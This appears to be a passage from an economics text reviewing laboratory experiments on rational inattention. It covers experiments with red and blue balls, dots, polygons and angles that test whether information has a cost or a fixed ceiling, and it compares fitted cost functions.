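Experimenters set the rewards and the prior, so they can test the predictions that distinguish a cost of information from a ceiling on information. Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh ran four such experiments with students in New York. They circulated a first draft in 2017 and published the study in 2023; most of the numbers here come from their 2018 draft.

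All four experiments used the red and blue balls of the 2013 experiment, and the state was the number of red balls. Subjects knew how likely each state was and could look for as long as they liked. They could always be right by counting the balls, and a very few did. The others gained nothing by hurrying, because they had to stay until everyone in the session had finished. Each subject faced the same problem 50 to 75 times, and the experimenters paid for one of those rounds.

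When the size of the reward mattered, subjects earned probability points instead of money. Forty points, for example, gave a 40 per cent chance of a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, 40 points are worth eight times as much as 5, whatever a person's attitude to risk, so risk aversion can't distort the results as it could in 2013.

### Adding an option

Many models of noisy choice assume that a person's information does not depend on the available options. In random utility models, her tastes vary from round to round. In signal detection theory, she always receives the same kind of noisy signal. In both, adding an option cannot make her more likely to choose an old one. But if she decides what to learn, a new option can give her a reason to look more closely, and what she learns may make her more likely to choose an old option. Matějka and McKay had described such a case, and Dean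 and Neligh built an experiment around it.

In Dean and Neligh's experiment, there were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. A safe action always paid 50 points towards a prize of $20. Action b paid 52 or 55 points if there were 51 red balls and 30 or 40 if there were 49, depending on the version. With only these two actions available, subjects gained little by looking closely. Dean and Neligh then added an action c that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51.

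When there were 51 red balls, the 28 subjects chose b 28.3 per cent of the time without c and 55.6 per cent with it. When there were 49, b's share rose only from 4.8 to 6.6 per cent. Eleven subjects individually showed a significant increase inconsistent with fixed information.

This excludes a person whose experiment never changes, but not one with a ceiling on information. Suppose a person is limited to 0.111 nats and b pays 40 or 55 points. Without c, she takes b only when she is at least two-thirds sure that there are 51 red balls, so her best experiment rarely points to b but is reliable when it does. She chooses b in 44 per cent of the rounds with 51 red balls. When c is available, both mistakes lose her about the same number of points, so she switches to a more balanced experiment that uses the same amount of information, and she chooses b in 69 per cent of those rounds.

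### Raising the reward

In the next experiment, 52 subjects earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize for correctly saying whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The table pools their choices. Each posterior is the probability that there were 49 red balls, given the answer subjects chose. κ is the cost per unit of information at which the Shannon cost would explain the accuracy at that reward.

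| Reward (points) | Right answers | Posteriors | Implied κ (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.8% | 0.65 and 0.30 | 7 |
| 40 | 71.2% | 0.69 and 0.27 | 44 |
| 70 | 72.1% | 0.70 and 0.25 | 74 |
| 95 | 75.3% | 0.74 and 0.23 | 85 |

An information cost can explain these choices only if accuracy does not fall as the reward rises and subjects choose the answer their evidence favours. The pooled data meet both conditions, and 81 per cent of subjects showed no significant violation of either. The test is lenient because it does not restrict how fast accuracy rises.

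The Shannon cost fails because it requires κ to be the same at every reward. With a constant κ, someone who is right 66.8 per cent of the time for 5 points should be right 99.6 per cent of the time for 40, but subjects were right only 71.2 per cent of the time. The rewards were probability points, so how subjects valued them is unlikely to explain the gap. κ would be constant only if 95 points were worth just 1.6 times as much to subjects as 5 points.

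Pooling subjects could also make accuracy appear to respond slowly to rewards. If half the subjects counted every ball and the other half always guessed, the group would be right 75 per cent of the time at every reward, even if each person had a Shannon cost with their own κ. Dean and Neligh therefore compared each subject's accuracy at pairs of rewards. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon cost implies, and in 8 it rose significantly more. Differences in difficulty between rounds could still bias a single person's results in the same direction, but Dean and Neligh expect these differences to be small because the positions of so many balls average out.

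Subjects were also more accurate in the first quarter of the session than later, but leaving out that quarter doesn't change the conclusion. Without it, 25 subjects responded significantly too slowly for the Shannon cost between 40 and 70 points, and 2 responded too fast.

### What these data imply for posterior separability

When only the reward changes, Denti's test requires that no posterior at a higher reward fall between the two posteriors at a lower reward. The pooled posteriors in the table pass. But if a person errs equally often in both states, the test requires only that accuracy not fall as the reward rises, which any information cost already implies. The experiment is therefore a weak test of posterior separability.

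The assumption of a posterior-separable cost is less convincing in problems with more actions than states. With two states, a person with such a cost needs only two posteriors, so apart from ties she uses at most two of the three actions in the experiment with b and c. But a person who forms an impression of each screen might well be sure there are 49 red balls in some rounds, sure there are 51 in others, and undecided in the rest, when she would take the safe action, and so use all three actions. The pooled choices can't show whether individual subjects do this, because different subjects may use different pairs of actions.

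Denti, who found the assumption compelling in some experimental situations and not in others, proposed a generalisation to deal with some of its shortcomings.

### Changing the prior

Invariant posteriors are the sharpest prediction of a cost with the same T at every prior. To test this prediction, Dean and Neligh told 54 subjects that there were 47 red balls with probability 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 or 0.85, and 53 otherwise. A correct answer paid $10 at every prior.

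Each subject's choices at the even prior show how sure she was (her posterior) when she answered "47". At a prior above that posterior, she should stop learning and always give the likelier answer, and at a prior below it she should keep both posteriors. When they answered "47" at the even prior, 14 subjects were less than 60 per cent sure on average, and 16 were at least 85 per cent sure.

At a prior of 0.6, 5 of the 14 subjects who should have stopped learning always gave the more likely answer. At 0.75, 7 of 26 did, and at 0.85, 11 of 38. Among those who should have continued, 0 of 40, 2 of 28 and 2 of 16 did. Subjects who should have stopped were more likely to do so, but most did not. The criterion is strict, since giving the less likely answer, "53", even once in 50 rounds counts as learning. Someone who would otherwise not look might also do so when a screen is unusually easy. For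 this reason, Dean and Neligh treat the success rate as a lower bound.

Support for the other half of the prediction was stronger. Dean and Neligh pooled the subjects whose posteriors at the even prior were significantly above the new prior and compared their posteriors at the two priors. Only one of the six comparisons showed a difference at the 10 per cent level, in the posterior after "53" at a prior of 0.75. The groups had only 28, 10 and 8 members, so the tests could have missed moderate shifts.

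A ceiling on mutual information predicts a large shift in posteriors when the prior changes. A subject with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 at an even prior uses 0.368 nats. With the same amount at a prior of 0.85, where there is less to learn, her posteriors would be 0.99 and 0.01. The ceiling also predicts that she would never stop learning, but 11 subjects apparently did at that prior. A limit that allowed the same tests at every prior could explain why they always gave the likelier answer, because a weak test can't overturn a strong prior.

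Subjects took the prior into account. A person who ignored it would often answer "53" when the evidence was too weak to justify it, but at most 2 per cent of subjects did so significantly often at priors of 0.6 and 0.75, and 11 per cent did at 0.85.

Denti notes that his test for a single T at every prior cannot be applied to this experiment, because the menu never changed. He suggests raising the stakes and the prior together, which Dean and Neligh's design would allow.

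### States that are hard to tell apart

In the fourth experiment, 23 subjects said whether the number of red balls was in the lower or the upper half of its range, for $10. The narrowest range was 47 to 54 balls and the widest was 41 to 60, and all the numbers in a range were equally likely. Payment depended only on the half, so the Shannon cost predicts the same accuracy at 41 balls as at 50.

Subjects' accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional ball of distance from the threshold of 50, a highly significant effect. The data therefore violate the axiom Only Payoffs Matter and are inconsistent with every invariant cost, including the Csiszár costs and those in Ui's family. The data are also inconsistent with Caplin and Dean's generalised entropies, because these treat equally likely states alike.

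The result doesn't count against posterior separability, since T can make some pairs of states harder to distinguish than others. Hébert and Woodford (2020) derived costs for this purpose in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, using the same T at every prior. Dean and Neligh used a simple version with two cost parameters, one for a neighbourhood containing all the states and one for the small neighbourhoods formed by each pair of adjacent numbers.

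### Which cost function fits best

Dean and Neligh fitted several cost functions to the pooled data from the reward experiment and the threshold experiment. The table gives each function's Akaike score, which penalises extra parameters. A lower score is better. With only two states, the neighbourhoods make no difference.

| Cost function | Changed rewards | Distance from the threshold | Both together |
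|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| Neighbourhoods with Shannon entropy | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| Neighbourhoods with information raised to a power | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Neighbourhoods with generalised entropy | 42 | 315 | 624 |

Fitting the data requires both a slower response to rewards and a measure of how alike the states are. The response can be slowed with generalised entropy, which keeps the cost linear in mixtures, or with a power of mutual information, which doesn't. The two fit the data almost equally well, though generalised entropy has a small advantage when the two experiments are combined. The prizes differed between experiments, so that estimate assumes that a $40 prize is worth four times as much as a $10 one.

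In the reward experiment, the estimated power is 4.23. A power of 1 means a constant marginal cost of information. As the power grows, the cost approaches a ceiling, since information costs almost nothing up to a certain amount and a great deal beyond it. The pooled response to rewards therefore lies between a constant marginal cost and a ceiling. In the same experiment, the estimate of ρ, the parameter of generalised entropy, is 13.4, compared with 7.0 in 2013. Economists therefore can't apply the value of ρ from one task to another, even when both involve red and blue balls.

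The best-fitting cost function also varied from person to person. In the reward experiment, one of the two flexible costs fitted best for 42 per cent of subjects, the Shannon cost for 29 per cent, and a model in which subjects learned nothing for 29 per cent. In the prior experiment, the power function fitted best for the largest group, 43 per cent. It is the only one of these costs under which posteriors move with the prior, so this result is stronger evidence against invariant posteriors than the direct comparisons were.

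In their 2017 abstract, Dean and Neligh reported more support for posterior-separable costs than for the Shannon cost. The published abstract no longer mentions the class, and they instead favour a generalisation of the Shannon model that responds more flexibly to incentives and makes some states harder to distinguish. This weaker conclusion suits the data better, given how well the power function fits.

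### Individual cost functions

Four reward levels are too few to trace one person's cost function in detail. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, used 100 levels. Their 81 subjects counted dots on a screen, and the number of dots was equally likely to be 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42. The reward for a right answer took every value from 1 to 100 points. These points went towards a prize of $10 for 41 of the subjects and $20 for the other 40.

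Dewan and Neligh call the probability of a right answer at each reward the performance function. If the marginal cost of accuracy rises smoothly, the analyst can recover the cost from this function, much as one can recover a competitive firm's cost from its supply curve. A Shannon cost gives a logistic performance function. A cost based on Tsallis entropy also allows functions that are concave throughout or steep at both ends. If information has a fixed cost, performance jumps once from low to high as the reward rises. If the cost depends on the precision of a normally distributed signal, performance is concave.

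More than 85 per cent of subjects behaved in a way consistent with some information cost, but only just over half became more accurate as the reward rose. Mutual information or Tsallis entropy best fitted about two-thirds of these subjects, a fixed cost best fitted a quarter, and the precision cost best fitted a seventh.

The quarter of subjects with a fixed cost are a problem for posterior separability. In this task, any strictly convex T makes accuracy rise continuously with the reward, because tossing a coin between two levels of accuracy and then merging the signals always costs less than the average cost of the two levels. Such a T therefore can't produce a jump in accuracy. With only one choice at each reward, however, a jump is hard to tell from a steep slope. Many economic models assume a continuous, convex cost, but only about a third of the responsive subjects had data consistent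 with one.

### Testing for a ceiling

If the ceiling binds, accuracy in these tasks doesn't change with the reward. Caplin and colleagues' No Improving Switches condition tests this for any fixed set of experiments by checking whether the experiment used at one reward would have earned more at another than the one used there.

Caplin and colleagues apply the condition to Dean and Neligh's reward experiment. With 5 points at stake, subjects earned an average of 3.34 points per round, but they would have earned 3.56 if they had been as accurate as they were with 40 points at stake. This shortfall is inconsistent with subjects choosing the best experiment from a fixed set.

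An information cost can explain the same choices. When the reward was 40 points, subjects earned 28.5 points per round, 1.7 more than they would have earned with the accuracy they had when it was 5 points. Using the better experiment for the 5-point reward as well would have gained them only 0.2 points per round, which may not have been worth its cost.

The researchers ran the same test on four other datasets. One came from Dean and Neligh's published article, in which 55 subjects judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct, for 5 or 95 points. Another came from an online experiment in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018), in which participants saw 24 polygons and said whether more had seven sides or nine, for 1 to 32 points towards a prize of $10. The other two came from Dewan and Neligh (2020), the published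 version of the dot-counting study, in which subjects also judged whether an angle measured 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees.

| Task | Right answers at the lowest and highest rewards | p-value for a fixed set of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or 51 red balls | 67% and 75% | below 0.01 |
| Equations | 83% and 84% | 0.38 |
| Polygons | 63% and 68% | below 0.01 |
| Counting dots | 48% and 71% | below 0.01 |
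| Angles | 45% and 44% | 0.54 |

For dots and angles, the table compares the lowest and highest quarters of the reward range. A guess would be right 20 per cent of the time.

In the tasks with balls, polygons and dots, the test rejects the hypothesis that subjects choose from a fixed set of information structures. This rules out Sims's limit on mutual information and a ceiling on any other measure of information.

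Pooling matters less for testing a ceiling than for testing the Shannon cost, because if no subject's accuracy responds to the reward, the average can't respond either. The pooled rejection therefore shows that a ceiling fails for some people, but many others may still have one. Dewan and Neligh found that almost half of their subjects didn't respond to the reward.

The equation task gives little evidence either way. Subjects already answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time when the reward was 5 points, which left little room for improvement, and the task offered only two reward levels.

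In the polygon data, pooled accuracy fell from 69 per cent at 16 points to 68 per cent at 32, which also violates the weaker condition that holds under any information cost. The drop is probably noise, since each person had only two rounds at 32 points.

Caplin, Martin and Marx also applied the test to a machine-learning algorithm that identifies pneumonia from chest X-rays. When they varied the loss function used in training, the algorithm's predictions violated No Improving Switches but did not violate either of the weaker conditions.

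### Why angles are different

The angle task is the only one in which higher rewards didn't raise accuracy, which was 45, 44, 46 and 44 per cent in successive quarters of the reward range. The test doesn't reject a fixed set of experiments for either prize group, whichever of the reported p-values is used. The January 2025 draft by Caplin and colleagues gives p-values of 0.45 for the $10 prize group and 0.72 for the $20 prize group in its introduction, but 0.53 and 0.86 in its table of results. The March 2026 version gives 0.53 and 0.86 throughout.

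The same subjects had responded strongly to the reward when they counted dots, so the difference comes from the task. A person can check her answer by recounting the dots, but she can't check her estimate of an angle without a protractor, however long she stares at it. Caplin and colleagues conclude that a ceiling suits tasks in which extra effort barely improves perception.

The 2026 version adds evidence from the polygon experiment, in which the numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes differed by 1, 2, 3 or 6. With a difference of 6, accuracy rose from 72 per cent at 1 point to 80 per cent at 32. With a difference of 1, it rose from 58 per cent to 63 and then fell to 59. Caplin and colleagues read this as a gradient, with the angle task at the far end, where perception is so hard to improve that it behaves like a fixed capacity. But the test still rejects a fixed set for the hardest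 polygons, and nobody has yet designed an experiment to find where that behaviour begins.

The stakes may also be too low to justify the effort. Dewan and Neligh paid each subject for two of 200 rounds, so even a right answer that earned 100 points towards a $20 prize was worth 20 cents in expectation. In Dean and Neligh's reward experiment, a right answer was worth between 1 and 19 cents. For $500, someone might judge angles better by holding up the corner of a sheet of paper as a right angle and folding it.

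### A ceiling on the whole session

No Improving Switches treats every decision separately, so it doesn't rule out a ceiling shared by the whole session. As in the example of the hundred machines, such a ceiling looks like a cost until all the rewards rise together.

Dewan and Neligh's two prize groups allow a rough comparison, because each point is worth twice as much with a $20 prize as with a $10 prize. In the dot task, accuracy in the four quarters of the reward range was 46, 53, 60 and 69 per cent with the $10 prize and 49, 55, 67 and 74 per cent with the $20 prize.

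The group with the $20 prize was more accurate throughout than the group with the $10 prize, as a price implies, but the gap was small compared with the effect of points within a session. In the top quarter of the range, the $10 prize was worth $8.80 on average, and subjects were right 69 per cent of the time. In the third quarter, the $20 prize was worth $12.60, and subjects were right 67 per cent of the time. Both values are before allowing for the chance that the round counted. If everyone faced the same price, the $20 group should have been the more accurate in this comparison, unless subjects valued $20 at much less than twice $10. Relative rewards thus seem to have mattered more than absolute ones, which favours a shared ceiling. But the groups were different people, about forty in each, and people differ so much in these tasks that chance could explain either pattern.

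### What symmetric tasks leave out

Nearly all of these tasks have a prior that the experimenter announces and symmetric payoffs, so every right answer earns the same and every mistake costs the same. Under a ceiling, accuracy must then stay constant as the reward changes, which makes a ceiling easy to reject. But the tasks provide little evidence on how people with a fixed capacity would divide it when some mistakes cost more than others. In the angle task, for example, an experimenter could pay three times as much for recognising 55 degrees as for the other angles. A person with a ceiling should become better at recognising 55 degrees and worse at the others, while a person whose experiment never changes would only answer "55" more often.

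Like the 2013 experiment, symmetric tasks can't distinguish a posterior-separable cost from one that depends on the total amount of information. Unequal payoffs would help here too. If an experimenter added an action that people took only when they were nearly certain of one state, a posterior-separable cost would leave their other posteriors unchanged whenever the old tangent line still applied, while a cost that depended on the total would change them. Each subject would have to choose from such menus often enough for the experimenter to estimate that person's posteriors, since pooling people with different costs blurs these differences.
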